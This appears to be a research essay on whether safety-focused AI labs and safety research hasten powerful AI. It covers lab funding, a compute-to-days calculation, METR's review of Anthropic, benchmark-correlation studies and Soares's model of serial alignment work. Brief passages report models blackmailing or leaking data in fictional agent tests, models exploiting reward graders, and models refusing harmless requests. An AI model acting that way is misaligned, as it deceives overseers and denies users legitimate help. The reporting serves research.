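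At that time Anthropic generally did not publish its capability research, to avoid speeding up the field. It had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and withheld it from the public until its lead over systems on the market had narrowed. This restraint did not last. In a pitch to investors that TechCrunch reported in April 2023, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". A year later it considered Claude 3 noticeably beyond the state of the art on release, and said when asked that it had no policy against such releases.

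Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, still includes the company's founding purpose. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI". A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board, while the founders jointly hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. This plan is very different from the company's earlier practice of keeping its capability research to itself for fear of speeding up AI progress.

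### How much they raised, and from whom

OpenAI's founders announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but the non-profit received about $130 million in donations. In 2019 it set up a commercial arm that capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and Microsoft invested $1 billion. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion.

Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had funded research on AI risk for years, led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, then head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and a large donor to the same cause, led a second round of $580 million in 2022. By October 2026, according to Mowshowitz, the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it.

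Safety most plausibly attracted the first $704 million, since the lead investors cared about AI risk and might not have backed an ordinary AI company. That is half a percent of the $141 billion total. A critic could count the whole total, because the later rounds would not have happened without the first money. But most of the total is unspent. Anthropic has so far spent, on net, about $10 billion of investors' money, which is coincidentally the sum that Habryka attributed to ChatGPT. The rest matters mainly because holding it makes suppliers more willing to sign long contracts.

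Two younger companies allow a rough comparison. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence raised about $3 billion in 2024 and 2025 without a product. Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, which emphasized safety much less, raised about $2 billion in 2025 before releasing a product. Both founders had been senior figures at OpenAI. Two cases are weak evidence, but investors seem willing to put billions into companies founded by such people whether or not the companies promise safety.

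### Why such laboratories might bring AI sooner

The promise may have mattered more for recruitment. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, told *Wired* in 2016 that he had turned down offers of two or three times his market value to join. A non-profit with $130 million probably could not have outbid Google on salary for a whole team of such researchers.

Some of the people OpenAI gathered went on to change what others believed about AI. In 2020 a group there, including several of Anthropic's later founders, published scaling laws, formulas that predict how much a language model improves with more data and computing power. The same year they released GPT-3, whose performance was consistent with the formulas. Investors could now estimate how much a model would improve if another hundred million dollars were spent on training. If a different laboratory had discovered the scaling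 laws two years later, the AI boom might have started later too. The amount of money OpenAI raised does not measure that effect.

Another competitor at the frontier also gives the other laboratories less reason to wait, although the size of this effect depends on how they respond. OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google, and Anthropic's wanted an alternative to OpenAI. Starting a new laboratory made sense to people who distrusted the leading one, but if everyone reasons this way, more laboratories join the race.

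### The reply from the laboratories' defenders

Defenders answer that the money would have gone into AI anyway. This is plausible for Anthropic's largest backers. In April 2026, Amazon committed up to $25 billion of new equity, on top of an earlier $8 billion, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years, according to the investment firm InterCapital. Much of the equity therefore returns to Amazon as rent for data centres. Without Anthropic, Amazon would presumably have built many of the same data centres and rented them to others, or trained more of its own models in them. But some of the chips would have gone to ordinary business computing, so not all of the money would have gone into AI.

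The need for access to frontier models is a good argument for staying close enough to the frontier to study the problems that matter. It does not by itself justify moving the frontier, and it was compatible with Anthropic's policy in 2022, when the company used an unreleased Claude for safety research. Defending being first also requires the claim that a company in second place can't earn enough to keep up, which the 2023 pitch predicted.

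The third defence is influence on norms and law. In September 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties stronger safeguards to specified levels of capability. OpenAI followed with a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. Outside evaluators had promoted the idea first, but adoption by a leading company helped. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists "AI safety is a universal practice backstopped by law" as one of five goals.

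The legal half of that goal is less advanced. According to Gan, six AI and chip companies committed in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to have independent auditors assess the controls. The accord reserves no computing power for safety research. Anthropic's draft for a federal law leaked in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, found it stronger than a rival bill in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than no law at all, because it would have overridden so much state legislation.

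### Amodei's proposals for pacing

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. His first concern was that AI increasingly builds the next generation of AI. He wanted companies to coordinate and to spend the time gained on safety research. In a second part in November, he outlined legislation with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

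The September call for a slowdown is strong evidence for defenders of safety-minded laboratories, because the head of a leading company has more standing to ask for one than an outside critic. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call. Critics will point out that Amodei's first concern describes his own company's business plan. Mowshowitz concludes from the registration statement that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

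Suppose that a laboratory has brought powerful AI forward by 13 days, and that one mandatory wait would delay it by the full 60 to 90 days. To offset the acceleration on average, the laboratory's existence must have raised the probability of such a wait by between 14 and 21 percentage points. That would be a large effect for one company's lobbying, but the required increase would be proportionally smaller if there were several waits in succession. If the laboratory had instead brought powerful AI forward by two months, no plausible influence over a single wait would offset it.

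### A calculation that turns money into days

The 13 days come from a simple calculation. Suppose that the computing power available for AI research doubles every *D* months, and that a laboratory's existence raises it permanently by a fraction *p*. The field then reaches every level of compute earlier by

*D* × log₂(1 + *p*) months.

With *D* = 6 and *p* = 0.05, this comes to 0.42 months, or about 13 days. If the doubling time is one year, the result doubles, because ordinary growth takes twice as long to add the same 5 percent.

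| Lasting increase in compute | Head start if compute doubles every 6 months | Head start if compute doubles every 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 days | 5 days |
| 2% | 5 days | 10 days |
| 5% | 13 days | 26 days |
| 25% | 59 days | 118 days |

The figures in the 2 and 5 percent rows are close to Christiano's guess of one to two weeks for a rise of that size in AI investment.

The increase has to be net of displaced investment. If a fraction *c* of the money would have bought compute for rivals anyway, *p* becomes (1 − *c*) × *p*. A gross increase of 5 percent with *c* = 0.8 is a net increase of 1 percent and a head start of less than three days. In the short run *c* may be very high, because the supply of chips is limited. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments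 in the third quarter, at significantly higher prices than it pays under multi-year contracts. A buyer who pays a premium for scarce machines is partly taking them from other buyers. Over several years, *c* falls as manufacturers respond to the prices by building more.

The result also depends on what the increase is a percentage of, the same difficulty that kept Christiano and Habryka from agreeing. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic was spending on compute at a rate of $22 billion a year, about 3 percent of the $740 billion that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest. But those plans include buildings, power and a lot of computing unrelated to frontier research. Measured against only the few companies that train the most advanced models, Anthropic could easily account for an addition of 25 percent. The answer is again 13 days if four fifths of that is displaced, and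 nearly two months if none is.

The calculation assumes that the extra compute grows in step with the rest of the field's. Money that arrives once and then stops has little effect, because later growth in compute far exceeds what it bought. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of compute. If compute also doubles every six months, an extra 5 percent for only the first of three years would complete three years' research less than two days early. A lasting 5 percent would save 11 days, or 8 days over an 18-month period. Over longer periods, the saving approaches 13 days. This limit is the same without the square root, which reduces the effects of the extra compute and of ordinary growth alike.

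The assumption that the growth rate stays the same is more damaging. If a laboratory shows investors that AI is profitable, it may shorten the doubling time. A fall from 6 months to 5.9, kept up for three years, puts the field 18 days ahead, which is more than the lasting 5 percent increase does. The formula also leaves out the effect of a laboratory's ideas. If the scaling laws of 2020 brought the boom forward, OpenAI's effect on the arrival date was much larger than an estimate based on its chip purchases.

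If the figure of 13 days is taken at face value, the requirement is small. Thirteen days is 3.5 percent of a year, so by the break-even condition a laboratory would have to raise the pace of the world's safety research by 3.5 percent for one year, or by 0.7 percent for five, if that pace is otherwise constant. Anthropic and OpenAI have almost certainly done more than this. For an acceleration of six months, whether from ideas or from a faster race, the requirement over five years is 10 percent, and it is debatable whether they have met it.

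### Anthropic's compute accounts

The six-month doubling time comes from Anthropic's accounts, which show its quarterly bill for compute and infrastructure quadrupling within a year, from $1.39 billion in spring 2025 to $5.56 billion in spring 2026. Gan treats this as a fast case because Anthropic was among the fastest-growing laboratories and spending is not the same as physical compute.

According to Huxiu's *Anthropic 首次公开招股书* (2026), a Chinese summary of the registration statement, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost more than ten times its revenue in 2023 and 1.6 times its revenue in 2025. Investors covered the difference. In the first half of 2026, these costs were only 48 percent of revenue. A reputation for safety that attracted investors in 2023 would now have to attract customers to have the same effect on compute. Anthropic has contracted for even more spending in the future.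 Rijo puts its purchase commitments and leases at about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure.

By Gan's reading of the filing, serving paying customers accounted for at most 38 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 and at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. The rest went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Anthropic's growth therefore matters more for the arrival date than the growth of a company that uses most of its compute to serve customers.

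Safety research received a small part of this investment. Anthropic estimates that it made up about 6 percent of the company's research compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, though Gan notes that the estimate rests on best-effort labels. AI-led research used about 12 percent in the same week, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing than frontier training, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports, so the percentage understates the effort.

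Anthropic published the estimate in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and added that it would expect the numbers to shift if the industry coordinated on pacing. It did not commit to a different division if the industry fails to coordinate.

### METR's assessment of the pace

The independent evaluator METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff and AI use. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

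Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR considers this estimate highly uncertain and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of an index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

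METR attributes perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI, though it thinks other causes played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. Anthropic's own measurements also show AI contributing more, with Claude leading about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

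Readers cannot check most of this. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. That is a respectable reason for a company worried about acceleration, but a company protecting its lead could give the same one.

There is also a discrepancy with Anthropic's public report in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that METR used figures from the private version of the same report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's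 early-warning threshold. On 2 November Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress. About a week later it announced that it had met the definition, because of what it expected from future models.

The finding about compute may matter most for the investment channel. The conversion from money to days assumes that a laboratory moves the arrival date by buying chips. If AI assistance now drives most of the speed-up, it also matters when a laboratory begins to automate its research. If Anthropic's existence made the whole frontier double its pace one month earlier than it otherwise would have, every later milestone would arrive about two weeks sooner. That is slightly more than the effect of a lasting 5 percent increase in compute. Nobody knows whether OpenAI or Google would have reached the same stage first, a month later or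 a year later.

### What would isolate the effect of a safety reputation

A company's accounts show how much money came in and what it bought, but not why investors and customers chose that company. Anthropic announced that it would spend the proceeds of its 2026 funding round on safety and interpretability research, more compute, and products and partnerships, according to *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026). The amount invested does not show which of these attracted investors. METR measured how fast the models improved, but not how fast they would have improved if the same people had founded a company with no interest in safety.

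The obvious rival explanation is that Anthropic makes a product people want. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes how revenue pays for compute, which leads to better models and more revenue. By Todd's figures, Anthropic's revenue has grown about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Both companies began with a promise of safety, so the promise alone does not explain the difference.

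Evidence from customers would help most. About 85 percent of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses, according to InterCapital. A researcher could ask people who buy AI for banks or hospitals to choose between models that vary randomly in price, ability and safety record. Their choices would show how much revenue the safety record is worth, and whether buyers mean the same thing by "safe" as alignment researchers do, since a bank may care about leaks of customer data but not about loss of control.

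Investors are harder to study because every funding round reflects both a company's reputation and its results. A stock exchange listing would let researchers watch the share price when something damages the company's safety record but leaves its products unchanged, though such events are less common than they might seem. METR's findings in November cast doubt on what Anthropic had told the public, which should have hurt its reputation, but they also showed that its models were improving twice as fast. Even a clean estimate from customers or share prices would give only the gross effect. Converting that into days of faster AI progress would also require tracing where the displaced money and chips would have gone.

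## Attempts to measure how far safety research raises capability

Capability spillover is easier to study than the effect of a company's reputation on investors, because researchers can test the same model with and without a safety method. Since 2022, some researchers have tried to make such tests a standard for judging safety research, while others have compared dozens of models to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything besides capability.

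### The safety-capabilities ratio

Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika introduce the problem in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* with three hypothetical models. Model A is the starting point. Model B scores higher than A on some safety metric and about the same on general capability, while model C scores higher on both. The safety metric alone does not distinguish B from C. Hendrycks and Mazeika consider B the clearer improvement, because extra capability can help or harm safety. For example, a model that plans further ahead may avoid irreversible mistakes, but it could also do more damage if misused.

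They ask researchers to improve what they call the safety-capabilities ratio, and suggest using measures such as accuracy on ImageNet, an image recognition test, as a proxy for general capability. They say more cautious researchers should look for safety work with almost no effect on general capability. Their example is anomaly detection, or noticing inputs unlike anything in the training data. More accurate image classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve it with little change in accuracy.

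Hendrycks and Mazeika give no formula for the ratio of safety gains to capability gains, and the two have no common unit. Nobody knows, for example, whether a five-point gain in anomaly detection is worth a two-point gain in ImageNet accuracy.

### The questionnaire in use

The same paper includes a questionnaire for safety researchers, with six questions about the balance between safety and capability. Researchers explain how their work improves safety more than capability and name a way it could hasten capability or catastrophe. They also tick boxes to indicate whether the work advances ordinary capability tasks, serves general goals such as reasoning or efficiency, concerns a skill that general cognitive ability predicts in people, or improves safety by improving capability.

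One sample answer concerns a set of text adventure games that test whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the team modified a popular software library to generate text from GPT-2 faster. According to the answer, this contributes to capability research, but the counterfactual effect is minor because similar tools already existed.

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) completed the questionnaire for a method of reading and steering a model's internal activity. They showed a model examples that varied in a quality such as honesty, recorded the model's internal activity, and fitted a linear model to find the pattern that went with that quality. They could then monitor the pattern, or strengthen it to change the model's behaviour. They answered that the method improves transparency and control but does not raise general capability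 "in any broad way", since the underlying model stays fixed.

The paper also reported that the method raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, by 18.1 percentage points. A later study by several of the same authors found that TruthfulQA scores mostly follow general capability. The self-assessment could still be right, because steering may have brought out knowledge the model already had, and a fixed model can improve on one test without improving on others. But even if general capability did not change, more correct answers make the model a better product.

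In their devil's advocate answer, Zou and colleagues wrote that people might become less concerned about deceptive AI, which could encourage companies or countries to race harder. This risk is more worrying than the possible spillover, and no capability benchmark would detect it.

### The Safetywashing study

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether popular safety benchmarks measure anything distinct from capability. The title is their term for presenting capability improvements as safety progress.

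The researchers first gave each language model a single capability score based on its results on 12 standard benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They rescaled the results on each benchmark to have the same mean and spread, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. This combination captured 78.3 percent of the variation among 27 base models and 70.8 percent among 26 chat models, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Among the chat models, Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85 and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

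Ren and colleagues then ran the models on the safety benchmarks, scoring each so that higher meant safer, and compared the rankings with those from the capability score. A Spearman correlation of 100 percent means that a safety benchmark ranks the models in the same order as the capability score, and −100 percent means the reverse order. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. The researchers treated correlations below 40 percent as low.

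| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability (chat models) |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long texts | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| ANLI | Copes with sentences chosen to fool older models | 81.5% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Answers graduate-level science questions | 77.7% |
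| Chatbot Arena | Wins users' votes | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoids stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resists automated attacks on its safeguards | −28.4% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | Avoids stereotyped guesses | −37.3% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoids unethical conduct in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Does not echo the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
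| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated strongly with capability. For some others the correlation was negative, because more capable models gave answers that flattered users more and showed more knowledge of weapons.

How strongly calibration, meaning how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, correlates with accuracy can depend heavily on the metric. Among chat models, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5 percent correlation with accuracy, while the root mean squared calibration error had only a 20.1 percent correlation. This is because the Brier score is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose one model is always 60 percent confident and is right 60 percent of the time, and another is always 90 percent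 confident and is right 90 percent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their refinement terms are 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the second gets a much better Brier score (lower is better) only because it is right more often.

Ren and colleagues concluded that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that making models bigger will not solve. This is good advice, because extra work on a property that improves anyway as models grow adds little safety knowledge by the arrival date. But the advice does not address whether the research also speeds up AI.

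"Safetywashing" also criticizes whole fields more broadly than its evidence supports. It judges "alignment" by MT-Bench, in which a language model rates a model's answers, and Chatbot Arena, in which the public does. An alignment researcher who worries about deception would not expect either test to detect it. The paper uses GPQA and QuALITY to judge scalable oversight, which means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge. These benchmarks supply hard questions for oversight experiments, which might compare how well people judge the same answers with and without help. More capable models score higher on the questions, but their scores are little evidence of whether the help works.

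### What later studies changed

In the broadest follow-up, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), Desai, Truong and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for the main analysis. They confirmed that scores on ethics and bias benchmarks correlate more strongly with capability than with scores on other benchmarks of the same concept. They found the same for privacy and unsafe behaviour, except that more capable models did worse on these benchmarks. The results were similar for models released before and after October 2024.

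Their findings also complicate the earlier study by Ren and colleagues, which judged bias benchmarks to be mostly distinct from capability, with exceptions such as the unambiguous questions in BBQ. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ's accuracy score, often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model, behaves more like a reasoning test than a bias test. They also found that a shared scoring format was about twice as good as a shared stated purpose at predicting how similarly two benchmarks ranked models. Some of the correlation between safety and capability may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice questions.

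The safety-capabilities ratio depends on which safety test a researcher picks, because benchmarks of refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content often disagree with others meant to measure the same concept. Models that are better at refusing harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones. A method could therefore score well on refusal, with no capability gain, by making the model refuse so much that it is useless.

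*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar flaw in R-Judge, which tests whether models can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work. A program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690 on R-Judge's headline metric, higher than five of the 21 real models. The paper also shows that a small sample can mislead. R-Judge and a benchmark of harmful tasks seemed to conflict across seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation across 18 models was +0.02.

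Safetywashing uses a larger sample of 26 chat models, but this is still small. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 28.5 percent is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −10 to 60 percent. Many of the models also come from the same few families, which widens the range. Correlations above 80 percent remain high even with this uncertainty, but it makes the line between "low" and "high" unreliable.

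Newer benchmarks for AI agents support the negative results. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) lists several in which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, models with more knowledge were more likely to blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (knowledge and avoidance of these behaviors had a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models). Those models date from 2024 and 2025, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest systems of late 2026.

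### The alignment tax and process supervision

An alignment tax is the performance a developer gives up by using a safer method. Adversarial training, which exposes an image classifier to pictures designed to mislead it, has a clear tax because it makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary pictures and more expensive to train. A high tax discourages developers from using a method. If the safer method performs better than the alternative, the tax is negative, and developers have a commercial reason to adopt it.

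OpenAI claimed in 2023 to have found a negative alignment tax. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) compared two ways of training a reward model to grade solutions to mathematics problems. Outcome supervision trains the reward model only on whether the final answer is right. Process supervision trains it on whether each step is right, so a solution that reaches the correct answer by bad reasoning gets no credit. The hoped-for alignment benefit was that models would learn to reason in ways that people endorse and can follow.

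A version of GPT-4 wrote step-by-step solutions, and people labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 of them. A reward model trained on these labels estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied the probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98 percent each would score 0.82. GPT-4 wrote 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems from the MATH benchmark, and the reward model chose one solution per problem.

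Lightman and colleagues reported that the process-supervised model chose a correct solution for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome-supervised model and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. On 234 new questions from science and mathematics exams, the figures were 72.9, 63.8 and 61.3 percent.

The comparison between the two large reward models was not quite fair because they were trained on different data. The outcome-supervised model was trained on far more solutions, and the process-supervised model mainly on wrong solutions that looked convincing. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, with the large process-supervised model grading them in place of humans. Process supervision produced better reward models at every amount of data. An earlier DeepMind study had found little difference between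 the methods on grade-school mathematics, which Lightman and colleagues attribute to that study's use of less step-by-step feedback.

Whether the tax was negative depends on what counts as a cost. Collecting 800,000 human judgements is expensive, while a computer can check final answers to these problems for almost nothing. The safety benefit was also an assumption. Under the LessWrong post *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, one reader objected that the experiment had tested capability and had not applied the method to safety. The reward model only chose among solutions from a fixed model, so the experiment could not show that training with the reward model makes a model reason more honestly. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of the result, which has the same title as the post, limited the claim of a negative tax to mathematics and left open whether it would hold elsewhere.

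Developers of reasoning models mostly stayed with outcome supervision, according to *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 model, with simple rules that checked the final answer and the format. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the company had given up on process reward models because a single step in general reasoning is hard to define, its correctness is hard to judge, and a model in training learns to exploit the grader. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports similar exploitation of a learned reward model for helpfulness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes models that learned to produce empty or nonsensical answers that their process reward model rated highly.

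Developers still use process supervision in narrower ways, often without the human judges. Some label a step as good if solutions that continue from it tend to reach the right answer. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes its labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and uses them to train a model that grades proofs written in ordinary language. These changes make process supervision cheaper, but they weaken the original case for it, because a step that leads to the right answer is not necessarily one that a person would endorse.

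### From a benchmark score to an arrival date

The process supervision result is among the cleanest measurements of spillover in the field, but it is very weak evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. Google's Minerva model solved about 50 percent of MATH in June 2022, and OpenAI reached 78 percent eleven months later, a gain of about 2.5 points a month. At that pace, the 5.8-point gap between process and outcome supervision equals about ten weeks of progress on this benchmark. The result did not bring powerful AI ten weeks closer, because mathematics is one skill among many and the companies that later trained reasoning models on final answers did not need the method. OpenAI has published little about how it trained its own reasoning models, so the experiment may have helped there without outsiders knowing.

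Correlations between safety and capability scores across models are even less useful for estimating when a capability will arrive. If a company trains a larger model on more data, the model's scores on TruthfulQA and on ordinary knowledge tests will both rise, even if nobody has done any safety research. To estimate acceleration, we need to know how safety research changes capability, but the correlation only shows how safety scores change as capability rises.

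Safety research could speed up AI through the deployment channel even if the property it improves has a low correlation with capability. For example, resistance to attacks on a model's safeguards is negatively correlated with capability, but a company that improves it may feel able to release a stronger model sooner. Research on this problem would still look ideal by the standards of Safetywashing.

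### A study that would measure the acceleration

A better study would begin with a random sample of safety papers from a given year, since famous examples such as RLHF are famous partly because of their commercial effects. For each method, researchers would train pairs of models that differ only in whether they use it, at several sizes and with several repetitions to separate small effects from chance. They would then estimate how much more computing power the model without the method would need to match the other on a broad set of capability tests. Measuring the spillover in computing power would let researchers convert it into time.

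Suppose a method raises capability as much as 10 percent more compute would, and compute doubles every six months. If the whole field adopts the method, the gross speed-up is 6 × log₂(1.1) months, or about 25 days. If 80 percent of that would have happened anyway, because others would have found something similar, the net speed-up is five days. If the method also removes 2 percent of the remaining hazard, it causes about 0.7 years of acceleration per unit of safety knowledge. At the illustrative pace of 0.5 units a year, the lost time would cancel about a third of the method's benefit.

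Researchers could measure the 10 percent fairly well. Estimating the 80 percent would require records of how often independent groups reached similar ideas and how much later they did. The 2 percent is the hardest to estimate because nobody can observe how much a method reduces the chance of a catastrophe that has not happened. The best substitute is probably the rate of serious failures in realistic tests that the method's developers have never seen. Even that would take a lot of work to measure, since existing safety benchmarks disagree with one another.

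The study would also have to cover the investment and deployment channels, which comparing paired models cannot measure. Companies could record which release decisions a safety result changed and by how many weeks, then share the records with an outside evaluator. Even a few dozen such records would be better evidence than anything published so far, but companies might hesitate to admit that a safety result had brought a release forward.

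### The case against avoiding all spillover

Hendrycks and Mazeika's advice may rule out some of the most useful safety methods, which may be useful precisely because they make models work better. Developers under commercial pressure are unlikely to adopt a method that adds nothing for customers. The questionnaire also includes a question about whether a method trades off strongly against capability, since competition would then threaten its use. Methods that pass both tests neither help nor hurt performance, and there may be few of them.

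Some safety problems are also hard to separate from capability, even in principle. Any method that helps people give good feedback on work they cannot judge unaided can also train a model to do that work better. Ren and colleagues cite this as a reason to regard scalable oversight as late-stage capability research. Defenders of scalable oversight can accept that description and still ask what other way there is to check the work of a system that no person fully understands.

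Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that researchers can work on many neglected safety problems without raising capability much, and that they can leave capability to others and study the results. This is a strong reply to a researcher who wants to improve general reasoning in order to study it later. It is weaker when the safety method itself raises capability, because then nobody else can supply the safety benefit without the capability gain.

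The break-even condition also counts against a strict rule of avoiding all spillover. Suppose one project removes 2 percent of the hazard without accelerating AI, while another adds 0.10 to the stock of safety knowledge, which removes nearly 10 percent of the hazard, but brings powerful AI two weeks closer. A researcher who followed the rule would choose the first project, as would anyone who ranked the two by their ratio of safety to acceleration. But if safety knowledge ordinarily grows by 0.5 units a year, losing two weeks reduces it by only about 0.02. The second project therefore has a net gain of 0.08, four times that of the first, and would lose its advantage only if it brought powerful AI forward by about two months.

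## A model in which alignment needs years that cannot be shortened

The break-even condition treats all safety knowledge as interchangeable, so it favours a project that brings powerful AI two weeks closer if the project adds enough of that knowledge. Nate Soares argued against this in *A note about differential technological development*, published in July 2022, when he ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment. He had occasionally heard researchers argue that their work was good on balance because it advanced alignment more than capability. He thinks most such work does more harm than good.

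Both sides accept differential technological development, the idea that humanity should slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that make it safer. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The two sides disagree about whether a researcher can apply the idea by comparing amounts of progress.

### A thousand person-years

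In Soares's toy model, aligning a powerful AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that different people can do at the same time, so 180 people could finish them in five years. He thinks 1,800 people over ten years is more realistic, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years come in four pieces of 25 years each, which adding people cannot shorten.

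The four 25-year chunks can run in parallel, so alignment needs at least 25 years. If powerful AI is 26 years away, the schedule has one year of slack. A project that brings powerful AI two years closer leaves only 24 years, so all four chunks are unfinished when it arrives. Soares calls this "a death sentence", even if the project also completes all 900 person-years of divisible work.

That project would have done 90 percent of the alignment research and shortened the remaining time by 7.7 percent, a ratio of nearly 12 to 1. Soares attributes to his opponents the argument that "two units of alignment progress for one unit of capabilities progress" is a good trade. In his model, this project's trade is fatal even though it is about six times as favourable. Under the break-even condition, however, the project is worthwhile. If 1,000 person-years of research are spread evenly over 26 years,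 losing two years removes about 77 person-years, while the project adds 900.

The break-even condition adds up knowledge, while Soares's model requires every part to be finished. Completing the divisible part early doesn't help if it would have been finished on time anyway. In 26 years one person can do five of the five-year pieces, so 36 effective researchers are enough for all 180. On Soares's more realistic assumption that only a twentieth of the effort counts, that means about 720 people. A smaller field wouldn't finish the divisible part in time, and an extra 900 person-years of work could then save the project.

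Soares considers work serial if it depends on having the right concepts for thinking about minds and optimisation, and more parallel if it stays close to the observed behaviour of current systems. His clearest example of parallel work is what he calls "AI psychologizing", in which many researchers study an alien mind with good transparency tools. He supports the distinction with the history of science, where a generation often has to grow up with a half-right framework before anyone can replace it. He has also observed that alignment researchers do not "stack". A talented newcomer usually starts a new line of research, so having four times as many researchers does not cut the time needed to a quarter.

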